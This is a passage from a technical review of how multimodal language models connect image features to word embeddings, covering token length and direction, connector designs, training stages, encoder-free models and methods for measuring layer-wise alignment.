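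$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\varphi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\varphi}$$

For an update of length 1 at a right angle to *h*, this reduces to 1/‖*h*‖. A vector of length 1 turns by 45 degrees and a vector of length 20 by about 3 degrees.

Over a whole network, updates turn a long vector much less if they point in different directions than if they all point the same way. A model with 32 layers makes 64 updates. If each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to each other and to the starting vector, they add up to a vector of length 8. This turns the short vector by 83 degrees and the long one by only 22 degrees. If all 64 updates point the same way, still at right angles to the starting vector, the long vector turns by 73 degrees.

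Normalisation removes the difference in length before the first layer computes its attention scores, but the difference remains in the residual stream. If a short and a long vector start in the same direction, the first update turns the short one and barely turns the long one. They then differ in direction even after normalisation, and this difference affects attention in later layers.

Qi and colleagues argue that long visual tokens affect attention more directly. An attention score is proportional to the lengths of the query and the key, so these tokens would get excessive scores. The model would then learn to scale the scores down, which would also weaken the information about each patch's position. Li and colleagues correctly object that normalisation happens before the model computes queries and keys. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal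 LLMs*, likewise note that rescaling a token leaves its attention scores unchanged in every language model they use.

Keys can still differ in length after normalisation. *OScaR* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's stored keys and values, includes examples where the lengths of queries, keys or values are similar within each modality but far apart between modalities. This can happen because the matrix that produces the keys stretches some directions more than others. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) but leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Visual tokens that point in different directions from words can therefore have longer or shorter keys.

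There is good evidence that visual tokens change direction slowly from layer to layer. Li and colleagues compared each token's running vector in consecutive layers and found that visual tokens turned less than text tokens in all four models they tested. The difference was largest in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the two models with the longest visual token vectors. Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens change very little between layers.

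Ovis 2.5, which builds its visual tokens from a learned table of entries, is an exception. The entries have an average length of 64.00, compared with 1.38 for its word embeddings, yet its visual and text tokens change direction at about the same rate. If the visual tokens are as long as the entries, their updates would have to be about 46 times as long as those of text tokens, which would contradict the assumption that all tokens in a layer get updates of similar length.

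Slow turning is less clearly harmful. Li and colleagues offer a proof that it weakens attention between related words and patches. They assume that updates turn vectors in random directions, so each step multiplies the expected cosine similarity of a visual and a text vector by cos *θ*<sub>vis</sub> cos *θ*<sub>txt</sub>. They then show that unequal turning angles make this factor smaller if the product of the two tangents stays fixed.

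But shortening the visual tokens changes that product. With updates of length 1 at right angles, the factor for a visual vector of length 20 and a text vector of length 1 is 0.999 × 0.707, or 0.71. Shortening the visual vector to length 1 lowers the factor to 0.5, so the similarity fades faster. Slow turning is a handicap only if the model has learned updates that bring related vectors together, and the proof excludes such updates.

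Retraining gives more direct but mixed evidence. When Li and colleagues normalised the visual tokens to the length of word embeddings, a model based on Llama-3.2-3B improved by an average of 3.0 points over nine benchmarks, but the simplest version of the method made a Qwen2.5-7B model worse on two image benchmarks. The Llama model's largest gain, 8.0 points, was on MMLU, a text-only test. A prompt without an image has no long visual tokens, so this gain must come from a change in how the model trained, not from visual tokens changing direction faster while it answers.

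### Direction

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared the directions of visual tokens and word embeddings in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, a related model built on Llama 3.1. They ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through each model's encoder and connector, sampled 10,000 of the resulting visual tokens and computed their cosine similarities with word embeddings. The average absolute similarity was about 0.06 to 0.08. They conclude that the visual tokens lie nearly at right angles to the word embeddings and that the connector has failed to align the two.

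Near-orthogonality is normal in spaces with thousands of dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 is (1, 0, ..., 0), their cosine similarity is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*, and a typical cosine is about 1/√*d*. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of such angles.

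In the 4,096 dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. The measured values for visual tokens and word embeddings are roughly five to seven times as high. In an experiment in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the closest of 100,000 random pairs in 3,072 dimensions were 85.29 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.08. An average visual token and word embedding are therefore about as similar as the most similar pair among many thousands of random ones. This similarity may not reflect shared meaning, because every cosine also moves away from zero if all word embeddings have a component in common and visual tokens point partly along or against it.

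An average over random pairs also can't show whether a visual token matches the right word. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, found an average cosine of only 0.0378 between text tokens. Suppose a connector turned a patch showing a dog into the exact embedding of "dog". That visual token would have a cosine of 1 with one entry in a vocabulary of 32,000 and an average of about 0.04 with the rest. Its average over the whole vocabulary would still be about 0.04, so a perfect match would look nearly orthogonal.

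Checking each token's nearest neighbours is more informative. Krojer and colleagues found better matches among vectors for words in context than in the embedding table. Even before the first layer, visual tokens tended to be most similar to contextual word vectors from the language model's middle layers. With the SigLIP image encoder, most matches came from layer 8 in OLMo-7B and layer 16 in Qwen2-7B. The embedding table may therefore be the wrong place to look for a match, and a low cosine with its entries is not a fault in itself.

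Orthogonality could still be a fault for computations that depend on the early layers. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it makes models worse at recalling facts about things in pictures, because the early layers that retrieve facts from names don't respond to visual tokens. But they report the cosines only for three models with poor recall, and not for Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5-VL, which did much better, so the cosines don't show that orthogonality distinguishes the weak models from the strong ones.

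Gröger and colleagues measure how the directions are spread, using the standard deviation *ω* of the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. It was 0.23 for CLIP's patch features and 0.05 to 0.06 for word embeddings. They prove that for vectors with a mean of zero and equal lengths,

$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

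where Σ is the covariance matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The effective dimension *d*<sub>eff</sub> counts the directions that hold most of the spread. If two principal components have variances of 4 and 1, it is 5²/(4² + 1²), or about 1.5. By this formula the patch features would fill about 19 dimensions and the word embeddings about 280 to 400. Real token lengths vary, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

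The difference in spread may matter more than the low average cosine. Gröger and colleagues calculated a connector from means and covariances alone, without any captioned images. It brought *ω* down to about 0.1, and models using it reached 96% to 106% of the usual average score after the same instruction training. That training may have repaired finer mismatches, but the result suggests that visual tokens don't have to match particular words before instruction training begins.

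### Number

A short question might take up 30 tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 for any image, even one of a blank wall. Softmax gives every position a share of the attention, so the image tokens can receive a lot in total even if each one receives little.

Suppose that in one attention head, each of the 576 visual tokens has a score 3 lower than each of the 30 text tokens. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so a visual token gets e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05, times the weight of a text token. The share of all the visual tokens together is

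$$\frac{576\,e^{-3}}{576\,e^{-3}+30} \approx \frac{28.7}{58.7} \approx 0.49$$

Each text token gets 1.7% of the attention and each visual token less than 0.1%, yet the image as a whole gets 49%. If all tokens had equal attention scores, the image would get 95%. A claim that images get little attention can therefore be true of each visual token without being true of the whole image.

The number of tokens isn't a serious obstacle in itself. Because softmax is exponential, a model can offset the extra tokens by lowering all their scores by a constant, and here a reduction of about 3 balances the two groups. A relevant patch can still get a large share of the attention among many irrelevant ones. After this reduction, a single patch needs a score 4.1 above the text tokens to get half of the attention, compared with 3.4 if the other 575 patches were absent.

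The balance does, however, depend on the number of tokens. If a developer cuts the visual tokens from 576 to 64 and the scores stay the same, the image's share falls from 49% to about 10%, and the model would have to learn new scores to restore it. By the same arithmetic, a heart trace of 300 tokens with the same scores would get 33%.

### Meaning per token

People use words and parts of words to express meaning, whereas an image patch is a square from a fixed grid and may contain half an eye, the edge of a table or only sky. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes visual tokens unsuitable input for a language model. Attention inside the image encoder also mixes information from many patches into each feature, so neighbouring tokens overlap in meaning.

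One study found that patch features from the same image become much more similar in the encoder's deeper layers. After passing through a standard connector, visual tokens had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.3823, ten times that of text tokens.

A cosine of 0.38 between visual tokens doesn't prove that they are near-duplicates. Suppose each token is the sum of a vector common to all of them and a part of its own, all at right angles to one another. The common vector then accounts for 38% of each token's squared length, and the remaining 62% could be different for every patch. Other work does suggest that some visual tokens are more useful than others. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) summarises the EmbedLens analysis, which separates "alive" tokens from repetitive "dead" ones and from "sink" tokens, some of which have unusually long vectors.

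Lee and colleagues' remedy, DiVT, replaces the patches with groups of similar patches:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between all patch features and treats two patches as neighbours if their similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. It makes the patch with the most neighbours the centre of a group, sets that patch and its neighbours aside, and repeats this until no patches remain.
3. It assigns every patch to the most similar centre.
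4. It uses attention within each group to combine the patches into one visual token.

A large area of sky can thus become one token, while an unusual detail keeps its own. At a threshold of 0.65, DiVT used an average of 48 tokens per image on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and 83 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. Lee and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DiVT at several thresholds and compared it with the standard connector.

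| Connector | Average tokens per image | MMBench | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 576 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| DiVT | 136.5 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| DiVT | 74.1 | 65.5 | 77.7 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| DiVT | 13.5 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 69.4 |

The remedy saved computation, cutting the first stage of training to a third of its usual time with 74 tokens. Accuracy rose on MMBench and ScienceQA but fell slightly on VQAv2 and TextVQA. With SigLIP as the encoder, going from 576 to 74 tokens lowered scores on seven of eight benchmarks, including TextVQA, where the score fell from 60.3 to 58.1.

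These results are better evidence of redundancy than of a benefit from word-like tokens. With 64 tokens, TokenPacker, a connector that compresses patches on a fixed grid without grouping them by meaning, scored 77.2 on VQAv2 and 61.1 on GQA, close to DiVT's 77.7 and 61.6 with about the same number. Grouping by meaning helped more with fewer tokens. At about 36 tokens, DiVT was ahead by 2.0 points on VQAv2 and 2.2 on MMBench.

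The benchmarks may also require too little visual detail to settle the question. Qi and colleagues randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks. They also retrained the model with all 576 tokens averaged into one, and the largest loss on three benchmarks was 8.5%. If a model loses so little with one averaged token, the benchmark is a weak measure of how well a connector preserves the separate objects in a picture. TextVQA is more demanding because it requires reading, and in the table above, DiVT's TextVQA score fell with each reduction in the number of tokens.

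## How connectors fit visual features to a language model

The connector in LLaVA-1.5-7B turns the 1,024 numbers that CLIP's image encoder produces for each patch into 4,096, to match the width of the word embeddings. Some connectors also reduce the number of visual tokens, as DiVT does, or keep those tokens close to the word embeddings. These extra steps can make the language model's task easier, but they can also discard details that later layers can't recover.

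### Four kinds of connector

Three of the four main kinds date from 2022 and 2023. The first version of LLaVA used a linear projection, a single matrix multiplication applied to each patch. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a two-layer network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron):

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

Here *x* is the feature vector of one patch, the *W*s and *b*s are learned, and *φ* is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

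*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the Q-Former, a module in BLIP-2 (2023), turns image features into a compact set of tokens. The Q-Former has a fixed number of learned vectors that act as attention queries, while the image patches supply the keys and values. Each query collects a weighted average of information from the patches, so the language model receives the same number of visual tokens for every image.

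Flamingo (2022) inserts new cross-attention layers into a frozen language model. In these layers, the text positions attend to the visual vectors. A learned gate scales the result before the layer adds it to the text's running vectors. The image takes up no positions in the input sequence.

The newest kind of connector builds each visual token from word embeddings. *AlignVLM* (Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) calculates a weight for each entry in the vocabulary and uses the weighted average of the embeddings as the visual token.

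| Connector | What it fixes | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or MLP projection | Width | Little detail, but tokens can land far from the word embeddings |
| Learned queries | Width and number of tokens | Small details that no query picks up |
| Cross-attention | Access to the image without visual tokens in the input | Processing of the visual vectors by the language model's own layers |
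| Mixtures of word embeddings | Width and position among the word embeddings | Visual distinctions that such mixtures express poorly |

Yoon and colleagues note that linear layers have become the dominant connectors because they are simple and perform well. Gemma 3 uses one, as does *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a Korean-focused model. Cross-attention requires many more weights. Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses it, has 11 billion parameters, 8 billion of them in its language model.

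### Visual tokens made from word embeddings

Masry and colleagues wanted to prevent visual tokens from landing in regions that the language model never encountered in text. Their connector computes

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(W_2\,\mathrm{LN}(W_1x))\bigr),\qquad v=\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_j\,e_j$$

The matrix *W*<sub>1</sub> projects the patch feature *x* to the language model's width, and *W*<sub>2</sub> produces a score for each of the *V* vocabulary entries. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's coordinates to a standard mean and spread. The visual token *v* is a weighted average of the word embeddings *e<sub>j</sub>*. Because the weights *p<sub>j</sub>* are positive and sum to 1, *v* always lies in the convex hull of the word embeddings, the region they enclose.

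The method rules out overlong visual tokens, but a vector in this region can still be unlike any word embedding. For example, the average of 100 word embeddings of length 1, all at right angles to each other, has a length of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them.

Masry and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with four connectors and compared them on nine benchmarks, mostly about documents, tables and charts. The mixture had the highest average score, 58.8. Ovis, which mixes entries from a newly learned visual table, averaged 54.7, the MLP 53.1, and the Perceiver Resampler, a connector with learned queries, 50.7. When the team added random noise to the image features, the average fell by 1.7 points with the mixture and by 25.5 with the MLP.

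These connectors differ in more than the convex hull. *W*<sub>2</sub> has a row for each of 128,000 vocabulary entries, or about 390 million weights in this model, far more than an MLP needs. It also starts as a copy of the matrix the language model uses to score possible next words, while the MLP starts from scratch. The normalisation layers may explain part of the resistance to noise, because they cancel changes in vector length.

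It is also unclear how the connector uses the vocabulary. Masry and colleagues averaged the weights over all patches from 100 document images and found that no entry's average exceeded 0.0118. They conclude that a patch can't be reduced to a few words, but the average would be as spread out if each patch had all its weight on one word and that word varied between patches. The entries with the highest weights were mostly punctuation marks, which the model used for white areas of the page.

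The connector beat the MLP by 10 to 14 points at restoring partly covered text, but it misread "Gorden" as "Garden" and "Llanengan" as "Llanongan". Masry and colleagues suspect that the connector favours common words, which would explain only the first error.

The gap between visual tokens and word embeddings may also be smaller than these papers assume. *LangBridge* (2025), which also builds visual tokens from word embeddings, reports that the tokens from an ordinary MLP already lie close to the embeddings of related words.

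### Training in two stages

LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages, and many teams have adopted this recipe. Both stages use the same loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1},v)$$

where *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>K</sub>* are the tokens of the correct text and *v* stands for the visual tokens. Suppose the caption is "a black dog" and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.22)/3, or 1.07. If the connector learns to pass on the dog's colour and the probability of "black" rises to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.61.

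1. In the first stage, often called projector alignment, only the connector learns. The image encoder and the language model stay frozen. The training data are 558,000 images with captions. The error signal travels back through the frozen language model to the connector, which learns to produce vectors that make the existing model write the right caption.
2. In the second stage, called instruction tuning, the connector and the language model learn together from 665,000 examples of questions and tasks with good answers. The encoder stays frozen. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 50 times lower than in the first stage.

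The first stage takes about 2,200 steps and the second about 5,200. Other teams freeze less of the model. Masry and colleagues trained the whole model in their first stage, and the developers of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think trained its image encoder throughout. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) argues that a frozen encoder limits what a model can achieve because the encoder can't adapt to the language task.

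The training loss also limits which visual details the model preserves. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a caption about a group of people holding a large flag. Training on this caption does little to make the model preserve the flag's colour or the number of people, even if users later ask about them.

### What the first stage teaches

Gröger and colleagues tested how much of the caption data the first stage needs. They trained connectors for MobileLLaMA, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, on different shares of the 558,000 pairs. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning.

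| Share of pairs | Average of 16 benchmarks | TextVQA | DocVQA (scanned documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.9 | 17.0 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 37.1 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 33.6 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 38.3 | 35.2 | 15.0 |
| 100% | 38.2 | 35.7 | 15.7 |

The first 10% of the pairs brought 85% of the average gain, and 20% brought 93%. Document reading needed more data, reaching 62% of its gain with 10% of the pairs and 78% with 20%. A different set of 1.2 million pairs did no better overall, peaking at 38.1. About a quarter of the average gain came from one benchmark, MMBench, where the score rose from 10.1 to 39.9.

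The team also averaged the weights of separately trained connectors. When two connectors started from the same random weights but learned from different data, their average scored higher than either of them. Averaging two connectors that learned from the same data but started from different random weights reduced the captioning score, which measures agreement with reference captions, from about 80 for each connector to 0.7 for the average.

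Gröger and colleagues conclude that the first stage mainly performs a coarse alignment. It moves the visual features into a region that the language model can use, and many different connectors do this equally well.

The averaging results support this less strongly than the data curve does. A network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which equals *x*. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function. But the first has input weights of 1 and −1 and the second has −1 and 1, so they average to 0, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every *x*. A failed average therefore doesn't show that two connectors learned different mappings, and a successful one may only show that both kept the order of units from their shared starting weights.

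### A connector computed without captions

If a coarse alignment is enough, it may be possible to calculate a connector instead of training it. Gröger and colleagues calculate their connector, PORTAL, using only the means, principal axes and spreads of the two sets of vectors.

In one dimension, let the visual features have mean *μ<sub>s</sub>* and spread (standard deviation) *σ<sub>s</sub>*, and let the word embeddings have mean *μ<sub>t</sub>* and spread *σ<sub>t</sub>*. Subtracting *μ<sub>s</sub>* from a feature *x* and dividing by *σ<sub>s</sub>* tells how many spreads it lies from its mean. PORTAL puts it the same number of spreads from the target mean:

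$$f(x)=\mu_t+\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}(x-\mu_s)$$

With many dimensions, PORTAL first finds the principal axes of each set. It matches the axis with the largest spread in one set to the axis with the largest spread in the other, the second largest to the second largest, and so on for 512 axes. It then applies the one-dimensional rule along each matched pair:

$$W_1=V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^{\top},\qquad b_1=\mu_t-W_1\mu_s$$

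The columns of *V<sub>s</sub>* and *V<sub>t</sub>* are the principal axes. The factors of *W*<sub>1</sub>, applied from right to left, express a feature in the visual axes, rescale each coordinate and rebuild the vector along the word axes. The map sends the mean *μ<sub>s</sub>* to *W*<sub>1</sub>*μ<sub>s</sub>* + *b*<sub>1</sub>, which equals *μ<sub>t</sub>*. It changes the variance along each axis from *σ<sub>s</sub>*² to (*σ<sub>t</sub>*/*σ<sub>s</sub>*)²*σ<sub>s</sub>*², which equals *σ<sub>t</sub>*². If both sets were Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), this would be the optimal transport map between them in the matched coordinates, which moves the points by the smallest total squared distance.

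In a two-dimensional example, suppose the principal axes of both sets are the coordinate axes. The visual features have a mean of (2, 0) and spreads of 4 and 1, and the word embeddings have a mean of (0.1, 0.1) and spreads of 0.2 and 0.1. To map the feature (6, 1), PORTAL subtracts the visual mean to get (4, 1), multiplies the coordinates by 0.2/4 and 0.1/1 to get (0.2, 0.1), and adds the embedding mean to get (0.3, 0.2). The original and mapped points each lie one spread above their own set's mean on both axes.

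The calculation needs 1,024 images without captions and takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. In an MLP connector, the result becomes the first layer, and the second layer initially leaves its input unchanged. The GELU between them roughly halves values as small as word-embedding coordinates, so the match in the finished connector is only approximate.

Gröger and colleagues compared PORTAL with a connector trained on all 558,000 pairs and with one that had random weights. All models then received the same instruction tuning.

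| Language model | Image encoder | Trained on captions | Random | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | CLIP | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLIP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CLIP | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 |

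PORTAL beat the trained connector in three of the seven settings and reached 98% of its score on average in the other four. In the three settings where PORTAL won, caption training had barely helped, adding at most 0.4 points over random weights. In the other four, the 98% average overstates PORTAL's contribution because random weights already reached 82% to 94% of the trained connector's score. PORTAL recovered between about half (with OLMo) and 96% (with Vicuna and SigLIP) of the gain from caption training over random weights.

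In these four settings it was also weaker at reading text and charts, scoring 93% to 98% as high as the trained connector. Gröger and colleagues suspect that means and spreads don't capture the spatial layout of characters. With Vicuna and CLIP, though, a connector that started from PORTAL matched the one trained on 558,000 captions after training on only about 4,000.

It is less certain why PORTAL works. The team attributes its performance to the closer match to the spread of word directions, but the match appears only across tokens pooled from many images. In these tests, a language model processes one image at a time, and within a single image the standard deviation of the cosine similarities stayed at 0.23 to 0.25, close to the 0.25 of random connectors.

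### What joint training has to add

PORTAL uses no information about which images belong with which words. It pairs axes by size, and two axes of the same rank needn't share any meaning. The largest axis among image patches might separate sky from objects, while the largest among word embeddings might separate common tokens from rare ones. Even the direction of an axis is arbitrary. If the second word axis in the example pointed the other way, PORTAL would map (6, 1) to (0.3, 0) instead of (0.3, 0.2), and the means and spreads would match equally well.

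The map preserves much of the information in the image, because similar patches still get similar vectors, but these vectors were not designed to correspond to words. After instruction tuning, the models answered questions about images almost as well as usual, so most of the semantic matching must have come from that stage, when the connector and the language model were trained together.

Captions can also teach semantic matching. Krojer and colleagues got usable captions by training only connectors, which would have been impossible if the connectors hadn't learned which features go with which words. The first stage thus teaches something that the second can largely teach on its own. With 3.2 million instruction examples instead of 665,000, PORTAL slightly outperformed the caption-trained connector, 47.3 to 46.5, in a setting where the two could be compared.

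Earlier studies disagreed about the value of the first stage. According to Gröger and colleagues, the 2024 study Prismatic found that skipping it could improve a model, while Cambrian-1, from the same year, found that enlarging the stage's data to 2.5 million pairs helped. Gröger and colleagues argue that skipping works when an untrained connector's outputs already fall in a usable region, and that more data help only until training reaches that region.

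Their results agree with Prismatic in some settings. Skipping the stage barely lowered scores with the two Llama models and the smaller Qwen model, but lowered them by 8.5 points with Vicuna and SigLIP. The explanation fits Cambrian-1 less well, because their curve levelled off at around 200,000 pairs. But they didn't test Cambrian-1's data, and captions that contain more written text could remain useful beyond that point.

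### Training on mixed modalities from the start

If most of the matching happens during joint training, developers could start joint training earlier. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal training as training a single model from scratch on a mixture of text and images, usually with a loss on the text tokens only. Such a model can still have an image encoder. Kimi K3 has one that was trained from scratch together with the language model. Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder, because Google DeepMind replaced the 550-million-parameter encoder used in the model's sister models with a 35-million-parameter projection.

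There is some evidence that native models connect images to their knowledge better. Venhoff and colleagues asked models factual questions about things they had correctly recognised in pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, compared with 30% for its original language model when the question named the thing in words. Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers class as native, scored 40% whether the thing was pictured or named.

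But Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which added images to a finished language model, did better with pictures (53%) than its language model did with words (49%). Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to its multimodal training on more than 4 trillion tokens. Extensive joint training may therefore make up for adding images late.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tests the timing more directly. It compares models trained on 1 trillion tokens each, with between zero and 800 billion tokens of pure text before the first images. Most visual scores fell steadily as the images came later. Models that were given images later also paid less attention to image tokens, which the paper calls "vision laziness".

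The comparison of scores is flawed because models that started training on images later also received fewer of them. Visual data made up half of the remaining tokens, or 500 billion tokens for the earliest start and 100 billion for the latest. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the number of image-text examples constant. Visual scores still dropped clearly when the first 25% to 75% of training was text only, so the timing itself matters.

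Brown and colleagues also tested what an encoder contributes. They trained every part of their models from scratch on common data and included the compute used to train the encoder in the total. An encoder trained together with the language model did as well as one trained separately beforehand. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, leaving out the encoder lowered the average score on visual questions.

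| Design | Average on visual questions |
|---|---|
| Encoder trained with the language model | 44.4 |
| No encoder | 39.0 |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion extra weights for all tokens | 38.6 to 38.8 |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion vision-only weights in the first 8 layers | 45.0 |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion vision-only weights in the last 8 layers | 35.1 |

Adding weights that only visual tokens use helped when they were placed early in the model, and they worked equally well in a separate encoder or inside the language model.

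Larger models might not need a pretrained visual encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without one at increasing amounts of computation. Those without one were less efficient throughout but improved faster. By extrapolation, they should catch up at about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations, and considerably later for captions and for reading text in images.

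Brown and colleagues trained models with up to 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and those without an encoder were still behind. In a separate comparison of five model sizes, the models without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to catch up at every size. These results count against the forecast but don't refute it, because the conditions differed. Chen and colleagues predicted the loss for the most efficient balance of model size and data, with an encoder of fixed size. Brown and colleagues used far more data than that balance calls for, which Chen and colleagues expect to delay the crossover, and in the comparison across sizes they enlarged the encoder along with the language model.

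*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found no advantage for encoders. Models without one performed better at small sizes and equally well at larger ones. Brown and colleagues trace this result to the encoder's learning rate, which may have been too low, and to the loss, which hid the difference in visual ability because it was an average that included plain text.

Models without an encoder seem to develop a substitute. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for an image or a recording hardly changed with the accompanying material in the first 12 of Gemma 4 12B's 48 layers. They then ran text, images and sound through these layers separately and joined them afterwards. The model answered questions that require both a picture and a sound as accurately as when it processed everything together from the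 start.

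## Where visual and text representations converge inside the model

Visual tokens that enter a language model far from its word embeddings may still resemble text in later layers, because every layer updates them. Researchers therefore measure alignment, the similarity between visual and text representations, at each layer. The depth matters because a layer can process an image like words only if their representations are already similar when they reach it. Published estimates of where the two converge range from the first layer to the last, partly because studies use different measuring tools.

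### Tools for comparing layers

The simplest tool compares a visual token's hidden state with every row of the embedding matrix and lists the words with the highest cosine similarity. Because the matrix represents words before any layer has processed them, the tool can miss meanings that later layers represent differently. It also returns a list of words even when the best match is poor.

The **logit lens** treats a running vector *h* from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and the output matrix *W<sub>U</sub>*, which scores possible next tokens:

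$$\mathrm{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

The logit lens scores a visual token's vector against each row of the output matrix, and the highest scores show which next tokens the vector makes most likely. This works best in late layers, since earlier layers may not use the same format as the output. Suppose the word embedding of "dog" is (1, 0) and its row in the output matrix is (0, 1). A visual token at (1, 0) matches the embedding of "dog" exactly, but the logit lens gives "dog" a score of 0. Krojer and colleagues describe a visual token whose nearest match among words in context was "couch", while the logit lens produced "es" or "potato".

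A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can find information in any format that a linear function can read. Finding information this way doesn't show that the model uses it.

**Mutual nearest neighbours** compares two whole sets of representations. As Caffagni and colleagues define it, the score for *n* image-caption pairs is

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\mathrm{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\mathrm{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

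where *N<sub>k</sub>*<sup>img</sup>(*i*) contains the *k* images most similar to image *i*, and *N<sub>k</sub>*<sup>txt</sup>(*i*) the *k* captions most similar to its caption. If a beagle photo is closest to photos of a terrier, a wolf and a cat, and its caption is closest to the captions for the terrier, the cat and a dog lead, two of three neighbours agree and the pair scores 2/3.

The score doesn't compare images directly with captions, so it works for models that have never been connected. For the same reason, rotating all the image vectors away from the text vectors wouldn't change the score. It can be high even when the geometric gap is wide, and a high score doesn't show that a language model could use the image vectors.

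### Visual tokens at the input

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied the nearest-embedding method, under the name EmbedLens, to two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They also grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens from 10,000 photographs by cosine similarity and found three types. With all tokens, the model's average benchmark score is 52.7.

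| Type | Share of visual tokens | Description | Average score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | About 10% | Nearly identical in every image, and some attract much attention | 52.8 |
| Dead | About 30% | Nearly identical in every image, with little attention | 53.7 |
| Alive | About 60% | Vary with the image | 50.1 (removing only as many as there are dead tokens) |

Removing the dead tokens mainly helped the model locate objects from a description, raising accuracy from 54.0 to 57.7. So 40% of the tokens appear to be dispensable in LLaVA-1.5. But Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL showed no such repetitive groups, so the three types probably come from LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder and are not a general property of visual tokens.

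Fan and colleagues measured meaning by checking whether tokens inside a labelled object had the object's label among their nearest word embeddings. About 2% did at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. Krojer and colleagues found a higher share, 32%, at the level of word embeddings because their judge accepted any fitting word, not only the label.

Fan and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are partly aligned with words before the language model processes them. This seems to conflict with the average absolute cosine of 0.06 to 0.08 that Venhoff and colleagues measured between visual tokens and word embeddings. There are three possible explanations:

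- **Different models.** This can't be the reason, because both teams studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B.
- **Different tokens.** Venhoff and colleagues sampled all visual tokens, including sink and dead ones. This explains little. Even if the 40% that are sink or dead all had a cosine of exactly 0, the alive tokens would average only 0.10 to 0.13.
- **Different statistics.** This resolves the conflict. One team averaged over random pairs, which hides even a perfect match, and the other looked at the few closest words.

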